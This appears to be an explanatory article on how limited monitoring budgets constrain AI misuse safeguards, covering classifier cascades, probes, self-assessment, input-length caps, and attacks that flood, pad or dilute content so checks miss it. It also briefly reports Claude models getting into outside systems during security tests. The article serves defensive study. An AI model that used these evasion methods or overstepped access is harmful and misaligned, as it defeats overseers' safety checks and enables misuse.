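# How attackers exploit limited monitoring budgets in AI safety checks, and how coverage can be kept

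## What is a monitoring budget, and why do AI safety checks have one?

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse dangerous requests. They also monitor users' prompts and the models' answers, looking above all for help with severe harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A safety check is any such examination of a request or an answer for harmful content, by a program or a person. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from an AI policy research institute, lists monitoring as one of five safeguards in current use. The others are filtering training data, further training after the main run, access control, and evaluations before release.

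A monitoring budget is the computing power, time and reviewer hours available for safety checks. An automated check uses computing power and can delay the answer, and a human check takes up a reviewer's time. The budget limits coverage, which is the share of traffic, and of each request, that a check examines. When the budget is too small for full coverage, some content passes without any program or person looking at it. An attacker can therefore target the limited checking capacity instead of trying to fool the check.

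### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most automated checks are classifiers. A safety classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold. When a score exceeds it, the system flags the text and then blocks the answer, hands the request to a weaker model, or sends the case to a person. A long exchange can produce many scores, so the developer also needs a rule for combining them, such as taking the highest or the average. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, treats the score, the combining rule and the threshold as one package because operators deploy them together.

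The classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless content that it flags as harmful, and a false negative is harmful content that it misses. Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, deliberately accepted more false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users. Two months later, it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker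 model fell by about 85%. Unlike a higher threshold, a better classifier can reduce false positives without missing much more harmful content.

How much harm a classifier catches depends heavily on how many false positives the developer can tolerate, and a good score for ranking unsafe cases above safe ones doesn't show how much it will catch at that limit. Gao tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the results that an AI agent gets back from its tools. The monitor used the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. Given one unsafe and one safe attempt, it scored the unsafe one higher about 92% of the time. But at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced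 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. Gao regards 38 cases as too few for a firm result (the plan called for 40). On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught between 64% and 78% of the target cases at the same 5% and 10% allowances, so the AgentDojo result doesn't settle how well such monitors work in general.

Repeated checks make the allowance tighter. Suppose each check on a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which Gao calculates as about 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. Checks on the same task are rarely independent, and without that assumption the figure for ten checks can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Either way, a developer who checks an agent at every step of a long task gets more false alarms, even if the computation costs almost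 nothing.

### Where the checks sit

The earliest possible check is on the prompt, before the model begins to answer. It can stop a harmful request with little computation, but it has only the request as evidence.

Other checks run while the model is answering. The best-documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in early 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, paired a classifier for prompts with another for answers. The answer classifier produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. In a successor system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a single classifier that first assesses the prompt and then examines the answer, batch by batch, alongside the prompt, so it can catch answers that look innocent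 on their own.

Developers can also check stored logs after a model has responded. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls such logs a cost-effective way to find patterns that real-time checks miss. For Fable 5 and models of similar capability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. A later check comes too late to block an answer, but it can lead the developer to close an account or fix a classifier.

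The last kind of check is a human reviewer, who usually sees only what a classifier has flagged. In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, authorised employees review flagged content when the automated system is not confident enough or the context is complex. People may judge ambiguous cases better than programs do, but human review is slow and hard to scale, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Letting employees read users' conversations also raises a privacy problem.

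### What runs short

The first Constitutional Classifiers show how these drawbacks limit what a developer can deploy. Anthropic's researchers began with a prototype built for strength, making its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded, and setting strict thresholds. In a bug-bounty programme, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a field. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it impractical for a product.

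Sharma and colleagues then built a second version on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of permitted topics and recalibrated thresholds. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. However, it needed 23.7% more computation, and refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues at the same company wrote that the extra computation and refusals had limited the system's use in practice.

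Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the 0.38% rise in refusals was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The rise comes to about 19 extra refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues later trained and calibrated a system with the same two-classifier design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the earlier figure reflects one particular tuning more than the design itself. Their successor system refused 0.05% and, by Anthropic's account, added only about 1% to the computation required, largely because it is a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more.

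Delay is a separate constraint. Chat users expect the first words almost at once and the rest in a steady stream, and Sharma and colleagues required their design to deliver both. A slow check on the prompt delays the first word, and a slow check on the answer either delays every word after that or falls behind the text already on the user's screen. Smaller classifiers are faster and cheaper but can be less accurate.

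Reviewer hours are harder to stretch, since no change in software architecture makes a person read forty times as fast.

Developers ration users' tolerance of wrongful refusals in much the same way as the monitoring budget, although it is not part of that budget as defined above. Sharma and colleagues first fixed the false positives they would accept. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false-positive rate. The researchers then searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within limits of this kind. Anthropic accepted many more false positives with Fable 5, though the safeguards still triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

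### The limits that follow, and what they leave unexamined

A developer with a finite budget has to ration checks. Few details of real systems are available (Sharma and colleagues withheld some for security), but the basic forms of rationing are simple to define.

A per-request cap sets a fixed limit on how much of a request the system checks, or on how many checks it runs on that request. The system doesn't check anything beyond the cap, even though the model may process the whole request.

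Sampling means checking only some requests. The sampling rate is the probability that the system checks a given request, so at a rate of 5%, about 95 of every 100 requests go unchecked.

A rate limit sets how many requests or checks the system will handle in a given period, and a queue holds the excess cases. Queued cases go unchecked until their turn comes. If the queue is full and the system drops new arrivals, those cases are never checked.

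A time-out is a deadline for a single check. If the check does not finish in time, the rest of the request goes unexamined, or the whole request does if the check gives its result only at the end.

For each of these limits, a system needs a rule for handling traffic when a check cannot finish. It can fail open and let the traffic through unchecked, which keeps the service running but reduces coverage. It can also fail closed and block or hold the traffic, which disrupts service for ordinary users. The right choice depends on the harm at stake.

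Attacks that exhaust or get around a check differ from the better-known jailbreaks that work by deception. In a deceptive jailbreak, the classifier receives the harmful content but scores it too low, and the remedy is a better classifier. When an attacker exhausts or gets around a check, the content is never properly examined. A more accurate classifier does not help with text that never reaches it, so the remedy is more capacity or better use of existing capacity. Flooding, which means sending so many requests or triggering so many alerts that checking capacity runs short, is a pure case of exhaustion. Padding, which means adding harmless material to a request, is less clear-cut. A limited check may cover less of what matters (a failure of coverage), or the check may process everything and give the harmful part too little weight (a failure of judgment).

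Telling the two apart can take some investigation. In the bug-bounty programme for the first Constitutional Classifiers, one report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 tokens reach the participant after the flag. They recommend testing classifiers and their deployment together.

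Suppose that a service handles a million exchanges a day and its classifiers flag 0.1% of them, or 1,000, for human review. (The numbers in this example are invented, but the rate is plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05%, although a flag there meant an automatic refusal.) If the reviewers can handle 400 cases a day, 600 go unreviewed. Saving them for later does not help, because the backlog grows by 600 every day and reaches 4,200 after a week.

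Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 flagged cases are harmful. If the reviewers pick 400 cases at random, they will reach about 20 of the harmful ones. Reviewing the highest scores first should do better, if the scores carry some information. The developer could also raise the threshold until the classifiers flag only 400 cases. Reviewers could then read every flagged case, but any harmful cases among the other 600 would go unread and would no longer appear in the queue. Blocking all 1,000 automatically would need no reviewers but would wrongly refuse 950 exchanges a day. If extra harmless flags doubled the total to 2,000, 400 reviews picked at random would reach about 10 of the 50 harmful cases.

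## How do AI developers divide work between cheap and expensive checks?

Most of what people ask a chatbot is plainly harmless, and a small program can usually detect that. Developers can therefore use a cascade, which reserves the more expensive check for suspicious exchanges. Sending an exchange to that check is called escalation, and the escalation rate is the share of exchanges sent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described cascades for their own models, and Anthropic has published enough figures for outsiders to verify the arithmetic.

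### What a cascade costs

Write c₁ for the cost of running the cheap check on one exchange, c₂ for the cost of the expensive check, and e for the escalation rate. Every exchange incurs c₁, and a fraction e of them incur c₂ as well, so the expected cost per exchange is

c₁ + e·c₂

The cascade saves computation whenever this is less than c₂, the computation needed to send everything to the expensive check. This condition is easy to meet. At 10% escalation, the cascade would save a little even if the cheap check used 80% as much computation as the expensive one.

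In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the same formula but simplified it by counting only harmless exchanges when calculating e, because they assumed that harmful ones make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. This is reasonable for an ordinary day, but it doesn't account for days when somebody sends many suspicious requests.

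The formula fits the first cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built the second stage on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage was about a third of its size and cost, and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. With c₂ set to 1, the expected cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that, or 77%, which is the share the paper reports. Its share is this large because it ran about ten times as often as the second stage.

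This cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than a single exchange classifier, which reads prompt and answer together and runs on all traffic. Part of the saving came from the newer second-stage classifier, which needed about three times less computation even without the cascade. The reported figures don't quite agree, since a threefold saving from the classifier and a 2.3-fold saving from the cascade (1 divided by 0.43) should multiply to about 6.9. Rounding may explain some of the gap.

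A cascade also makes false positives in the first stage much less harmful, because a flag only sends the exchange to a second check. Anthropic compares this to passing a customer on to a manager. If every flag meant a refusal, a check that flagged one exchange in ten would be useless in a product. The system as a whole refused 0.036% of production traffic.

The drawback is that the expensive second stage never checks exchanges that the cheap first stage lets through. Suppose that the first stage escalates 90% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those. The cascade then catches 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, and no improvement to the second stage can raise that above 90%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a first stage only slightly worse on ordinary data could still give an attacker a significant advantage if it is easier to fool than the second. Developers can reduce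 this risk by setting a low threshold for escalation. In the cascade above, the researchers set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. But a lower threshold raises e and therefore requires more computation.

Searching stored records raises the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had got into real outside systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. A fourth turned up in a set of transcripts that the search had left out, although they also involved internet access. Anthropic then ran a cascade over some 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, an escalation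 rate of 1.9%. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### Linear probes

The first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so the next step was to make it cheaper. A linear probe is a classifier that needs very little extra compute because it reads internal activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score.

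Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A separate classifier, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The earlier Anthropic study gives each check's computation as a share of the guarded model's, using illustrative numbers because the real ones are confidential. A probe uses about 0.1%, and a separate classifier that performs about as well uses 2%. A classifier made by retraining only the guarded model's last layer uses about 4%, and it slightly outperformed a separate classifier that uses 25%.

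A probe that scores every token as the model writes is harder to train than one that scores a finished text, because a single odd token can produce a high score and stop a harmless answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in operation. Another difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and harmful exchanges often start innocently, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give high scores to harmless openings. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe could give a harmless opening a low score without penalty.

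With both changes, the probe almost matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier on a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's safeguards. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse anything by itself.

It is less clear whether probes hold up against direct attacks. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output far more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues were more cautious. The attacks in their data targeted other systems, and they thought probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. The best evidence comes from red-teaming a complete system that includes a probe.

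### The production version of Constitutional Classifiers++

In the system Anthropic designed for production, a linear probe monitors every exchange as the model answers. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, again based on Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, so the classifier does not simply overrule the probe. The researchers had found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier tend to differ more than those of two separate classifiers. In their tests, the combination let fewer attacks through than either alone.

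Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of 10,000 exchanges, about 550 were escalated and 5 were flagged, so the only effect of escalating the other 545 was to use some extra computation.

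With c₁ close to zero, the same formula gives an expected computation of about 0.055·c₂, compared with 0.43·c₂ for the cascade without a probe. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction the paper reports. The reduction is about 40-fold compared with the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's figure of about 1% added computation assumes traffic on Claude Opus 4. On a model that needs less computation, the same second-stage classifier would account for a larger share of the total.

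Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on this system and found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would have worked on all eight. The paper calls this the strongest result of any system it tested, and the rates support that, but the counts are small. In 198,000 attempts, the older two-classifier design would have produced between three and four such vulnerabilities at its measured rate, and the cascade without a probe between one and two. Finding only one is therefore weak evidence that the probe made the system more robust, though it is better evidence that an eightfold saving did not badly weaken it. One reason for caution is that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using substantial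 effort and automated tools.

The 0.05% also comes from an earlier system that looked only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By June 2026, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, with their rate of under 5% of sessions, also covered cybersecurity and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), as Toohey (2026) reported in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because sessions are longer than single exchanges, but a developer who forbids more subjects should expect more escalations and interventions.

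### Letting the model assess itself

Anthropic has also found a way to run a strong check on everything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the system adds a short instruction after each response, telling Claude to assess its own conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, its priority for human review and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation.

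Reviewing a long conversation with a large model normally takes a lot of computation because the model has to read it. Here the model has just read the conversation, and the results are still in memory, in the KV cache. It only has to process the instruction and write a short reply. This adds less than 2% to the computation on production traffic, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, a Chinese report on the system by AI寒武纪 (2026).

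On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out harm that both missed. Self-assessment also depends on the model's ability. AI寒武纪 compares four sizes of model, and at the same false-positive rate the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. A company that sells small, cheap models alongside its best one can't expect equally good self-assessment from all of them.

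A false-positive rate of 1%, though low for research, produces almost 10,000 false alarms a day in a service with a million daily conversations, far too many for people to read. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with repeated high-priority flags, AI寒武纪 reports. One such investigation found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A pattern of that size is detectable even when the individual flags are unreliable.

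The obvious objection to self-assessment is that a model persuaded by a jailbreak to give a harmful answer may still be under the jailbreak's influence when it assesses the conversation. Self-assessment works against such an attack only if the instruction to reflect frees the model from that influence. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small, separate moderation model may understand less but is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate.

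AI寒武纪 reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. This seems to support O'Shei, but AI寒武纪 offers another explanation. A live block shows attackers what triggered it, so they can reword the request and try again. The two figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Both are reasons to use self-assessment as Anthropic does, in the background and alongside separate classifiers. O'Shei likewise expects providers to keep fixed controls that the model's own reasoning cannot override.

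### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks what a message is about, not whether the exchange is suspicious. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, describes a fast classifier that decides whether a message is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If it is, the message goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to compare content with a detailed list of threats. The reasoner decides which category, if any, the answer falls into, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

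Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, so a first stage that screens for topic should miss less, but it also escalates harmless questions on that topic. OpenAI's design might escalate most of a university biology department's traffic, while Anthropic's might escalate very little.

For Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the family, OpenAI added classifiers that read internal activations, as Anthropic's probes do. Some help detect the topic, and others run while the model writes in higher-risk uses. If these find signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. Only the few users whose answers are flagged have to wait for this second check.

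On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the whole monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases, more than it caught from the prompt alone (87.7%) or the answer alone (89.7%). In cybersecurity, the whole monitor caught 80.6%. The card's account of the monitor gives no escalation rate, false-positive rate or cost, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out what the protection costs or how it compares with Anthropic's.

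OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still lists biology classifiers among the model's safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of several versions of the model. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. The classifiers were evidently making up for a weakness in the model's own training, which OpenAI corrected after SecureBio reported it.

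### Why average cost is not peak cost

The formula c₁ + e·c₂ gives an average, but a provider needs enough hardware for the busiest minute. The developer largely determines c₁ and c₂ by choosing the classifiers, while the escalation rate e also depends on what people send. Harmless requests could raise it, for example after a news story about a virus or when a drug discovery company becomes a customer. An attacker could also raise it by flooding the service with suspicious requests.

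The table shows the cost per exchange at different escalation rates, with the cost of the expensive check set to 1.

| Escalation rate | First stage costs a third as much as the second | First stage is a probe with almost no cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The probe design is cheaper in every row, but its cost depends more on how much traffic is escalated. When escalation rises from 10% to 20%, the first design's cost rises by 23%, while the probe design's doubles because nearly all of it comes from the second stage. A provider with just enough second-stage capacity for 5.5% escalation would run short at 6%.

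However, the escalation rate can't exceed 100%, so the computation per exchange can't exceed c₁ + c₂. For the probe design, this ceiling is about 18 times the average. If the checks normally add 1% to the computation for Opus 4 traffic, escalating everything would add about 18%. The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% all the time, though on a different model.

The total computing power needed for checks is the amount used per exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges, which is also limited because a provider's hardware can generate only so many answers at once. Long exchanges take more computing power to check than short ones, so the provider should do the calculation in tokens. It can then work out the worst case before deciding how much reserve capacity to keep. Few companies could employ enough human reviewers to cover the worst case, because they would have to read every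 exchange.

Checks on stored records can take longer than live checks, which have to keep up with the answer or delay it. If the first scan in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts had flagged twice as many, Claude would have needed longer to review them, but no user would have noticed.

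## What happens to the part of a request that a check does not read?

Padding can work against a check by pushing harmful content beyond a per-request cap or by diluting that content within the part the check reads.

Dilution is easiest to see in a check that averages scores. Suppose a classifier scores each paragraph from 0 to 1 and flags a request if the average is above 0.5. It would flag a request that contains only a harmful paragraph scoring 0.9. Adding a harmless paragraph that scores 0.1 lowers the average to exactly 0.5, so the request passes. Using the highest score instead would avoid this, but every extra paragraph would then be another chance of a false positive. Raising the cap on how much the classifier reads would not help, because it already reads both paragraphs.

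### Amazon's web application firewall

The best-documented cap is in the web application firewall that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells to protect websites and other online services. The firewall compares incoming requests with rules for recognising attacks, and blocks or allows them before they reach the application.

The main limit applies to the body of a request, the part that carries submitted content such as a form or a file. On two Amazon services, the firewall can inspect only the first 8 KB, or about 8,000 characters of plain English, and customers can't change this. On several others, it inspects the first 16 KB by default, and customers can raise the limit to 32, 48 or 64 KB. Amazon charges extra for inspecting bodies larger than the default. When the firewall allows a request, the application receives all of it, including any part the firewall didn't inspect.

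Customers can choose one of three ways for a rule to handle an oversize request. With "Continue", the firewall applies the rule to the part it can inspect. The other two options skip inspecting the content. "Match" treats the request as meeting the rule's condition, and "No match" treats it as not meeting the condition.

The safe setting for oversize requests depends on the rule. If a rule blocks requests with suspicious content, the safe setting is "Match", which fails closed by blocking every oversize request. If a rule admits requests with approved content and the firewall blocks everything else, the safe setting is "No match". "Continue" fails open for the uninspected part in both cases. Customers who write rules in Amazon's web console have to pick an option, but other tools default to "Continue", according to *Body*, a page in AWS's reference for programmers.

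AWS advises customers to block oversize requests, with narrow exceptions for the ones they need. Rules written by somebody else may not handle oversize requests the way a customer wants, so AWS suggests placing a separate size rule before those rules. The exceptions remain a gap because the firewall still can't inspect those requests in full.

"Continue" is an understandable default, because a site that accepts photographs would stop working if its firewall blocked everything over 8 KB. But a customer who never looks at the setting may assume that the firewall has inspected every allowed request in full.

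### Size limits in mail and virus scanners

Mail filters have similar limits, and some do not report when a message exceeds them. Apache SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, has a client program called *spamc* that passes messages to the scanner. According to its manual page, *spamc* returns any message over 500 KB unprocessed unless the administrator changes the limit. It then reports exit code 0, the same code as for a message the scanner found clean. An error code for oversized messages exists but, according to the manual, the program never uses it.

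A fixed cap can also lose coverage without an attack, because ordinary content grows. In *spamc.README.Debian*, a note for users of the Debian operating system, Meyerhans (2025) warned that modern email probably exceeds 500 KB fairly regularly. He recommended a higher limit for anyone with enough computing power and memory.

Another option is to scan only the beginning of a large message. The developers of amavisd-new, a program that connects mail servers to scanners, adopted this in 2009. They wrote in their release notes, quoted by a contributor in Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 4469*, that large messages would no longer get "an almost free passage" through spam checks. This is better than skipping the message, but the rest of it still goes unscanned, as with Amazon's "Continue". Cutting a message short can also invalidate the digital signature that shows which domain sent it.

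Virus scanners have much higher limits. The *clamd.conf* manual page for ClamAV, an open-source scanner, gives defaults of 100 MB per file and 400 MB for all the data the scanner will process from one input, including the contents of archives. ClamAV can raise an alert when a file exceeds a limit, but this setting is off by default. The manual also warns that removing the limits or setting them too high could severely damage the system. Without a cap, an attacker could instead use up the monitoring budget by tying up the scanner with a single enormous file.

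### Harmless words in spam

Spam research also provides an early measurement of dilution. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two common types of filter, called naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both give each word a weight, which is positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. For naive Bayes, the total is

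log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term depends on how common spam is overall. Each later term compares how often a word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and is negative if the word is more common in legitimate mail. Adding such words lowers the total even though every suspicious word remains. The filter has examined the whole message, so the failure is in its scoring rather than its coverage.

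The researchers trained their filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. They set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though some of those apparent errors were really mislabeled messages. An attacker with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam past either type by adding 150 words or fewer to each message. If the attacker could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, 30 words were enough. Finding the most effective words this way took more than 60,000 test messages on average, which a provider might notice.

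The choice of words made a large difference. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Common words did work against naive Bayes, but in most cases it took more than a thousand of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) therefore slightly overstated the result when it summarised the study as showing that random or common words were ineffective.

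The more accurate filter was less robust. On ordinary mail, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But when the attacker could test words against the filter, maximum entropy let through nearly all the spam it had previously blocked, while naive Bayes let through 63% to 87%. Maximum entropy gave some words very large weights, which made those words especially useful to an attacker. In a brief trial with a 5% limit on false positives, the filters were also easier to get past. Developers of AI classifiers often work to much tighter limits.

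Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. They added 5,000 recent messages to the training data, including spam altered by the attacks, and duplicated these messages to give them more weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks, whether or not the spam contained the added words. However, the altered spam in the training and test sets used words from the same lists, so the result shows only recovery from a known attack. The researchers assumed, and said they hoped, that a provider could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

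### Input limits in AI moderation

Companies that sell moderation for AI systems also publish limits on input length. The reference page for Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* gives a maximum of 10,000 characters per text request. Documentation from 2024 for Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, which checks for jailbreaks and for instructions planted in documents, gives the same limit and says longer input produces an error. The developer can't mistake that error for a clean result, but still has to split the text, refuse it or let it through unchecked.

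Google has made reporting clearer in Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and answers. In mid-2025, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that detection was less accurate when a text exceeded the length limit, and that the service returned no error when this happened. That July, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google set the jailbreak filter's limit at 10,000 tokens and added a result that shows when the service has skipped detection.

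Google Cloud has since raised the limit to 65,536 tokens for most Model Armor filters. When a text exceeds the limit, a filter still reports a match if it finds something harmful. Otherwise, it reports that it skipped detection, which helps only if the customer's software treats a skipped result differently from a clean one. Model Armor also skips files over 4 MB.

Guard models are language models trained as safety classifiers, and the smallest can process only a few hundred words at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small classifiers with a limit of 512 tokens, and recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Researchers at ServiceNow, a software company, did this when they compared one of Meta's classifiers with their own guard model in *AprielGuard* (2025). They overlapped the segments to reduce the risk of cutting a harmful sentence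 in two, and used the highest score from any segment. They trained their own model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, so it can process much longer conversations at once.

### How well guard models handle long text

A guard model that can take in a long text may still judge it badly. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a lenient setting, on short harmful and harmless samples placed in neutral text from Wikipedia. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmful samples that the models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from 15 to 86 points.

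The models' accuracy on harmless samples fell by only 1.3 points on average. Most models gave more "safe" verdicts on long text, so a developer who watched only the false-positive rate would see little sign of a problem. A few models failed to give a usable verdict on many of the longest inputs.

To find out whether length or dilution was responsible, Chen and colleagues made a second set of long inputs containing only repeated copies of a harmful sample. The catch rate fell by 18 points on these inputs, compared with 51 points on the inputs filled with harmless text. Dilution therefore lowered the catch rate more than length did.

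The researchers then examined the internal computation of six of the models. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each part of a text contributes to the next step. As the harmless text grew, the share of attention on the harmful part fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it. When the researchers hid the harmless text, the catch rate rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. This is good evidence for dilution, because the models were judging the same harmful content both times.

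Other harmless text had a similar effect, with average losses of 33 to 41 points for ordinary conversations, computer code and Chinese. But the researchers made all these inputs by inserting a sample into unrelated material. A real attacker would also need the guarded model to find the harmful request and answer it usefully, which these tests don't measure. The 50-point figure therefore measures how much guard models weaken on long text, not how often padded attacks succeed.

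### Refusing or splitting long input

The simplest remedy is to refuse any request longer than the check can examine. This takes almost no computation and ensures that no part of an accepted request goes unexamined, but it does not prevent dilution within the limit. It also blocks legitimate long requests, and summarising reports or working through large amounts of code is a major use of language models. A developer could exempt trusted customers, as AWS suggests for its firewall, but would then need another check on their requests.

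Checking every segment separately deals with both effects, because no text lies beyond the cap and a harmful passage makes up a larger share of its segment than of the whole request. Chen and colleagues flagged a text if any segment looked unsafe, and adjusted the segment size for each model. Across five sets of tests, this raised the average score of six guard models by about 22 points. Most of the gain came from models that had done badly on long text. The scores of the two that were already robust changed by −0.1 and +1.8 points, so developers should test their own classifier before adding the extra checks.

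The extra checks take computation, time or both. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* documents a gateway, a program that passes requests between applications and AI models, which splits long text into chunks of up to 10,000 characters for Microsoft's service. It checks every chunk in turn, with no limit on the number of chunks, so the total time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Parallel checks, which Meta recommends, shorten the wait but need the same computation in less time. Longer requests also cost more. A 2024 copy of Microsoft's pricing page, *Azure AI Content Safety*, shows a charge for each text record of up to 1,000 characters, so a request of 100,000 characters would count as at least 100 records.

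False positives also accumulate across segments, as they do when a developer checks an agent at every step. If its errors are independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless 50-segment documents.

A more basic weakness of checking segments separately is that each part of a request may look harmless when the whole does not. Overlapping the segments helps only when the relevant parts are close together. The ServiceNow researchers designed *AprielGuard* to examine whole conversations and the work of AI agents partly because some threats emerge only from a sequence of steps.

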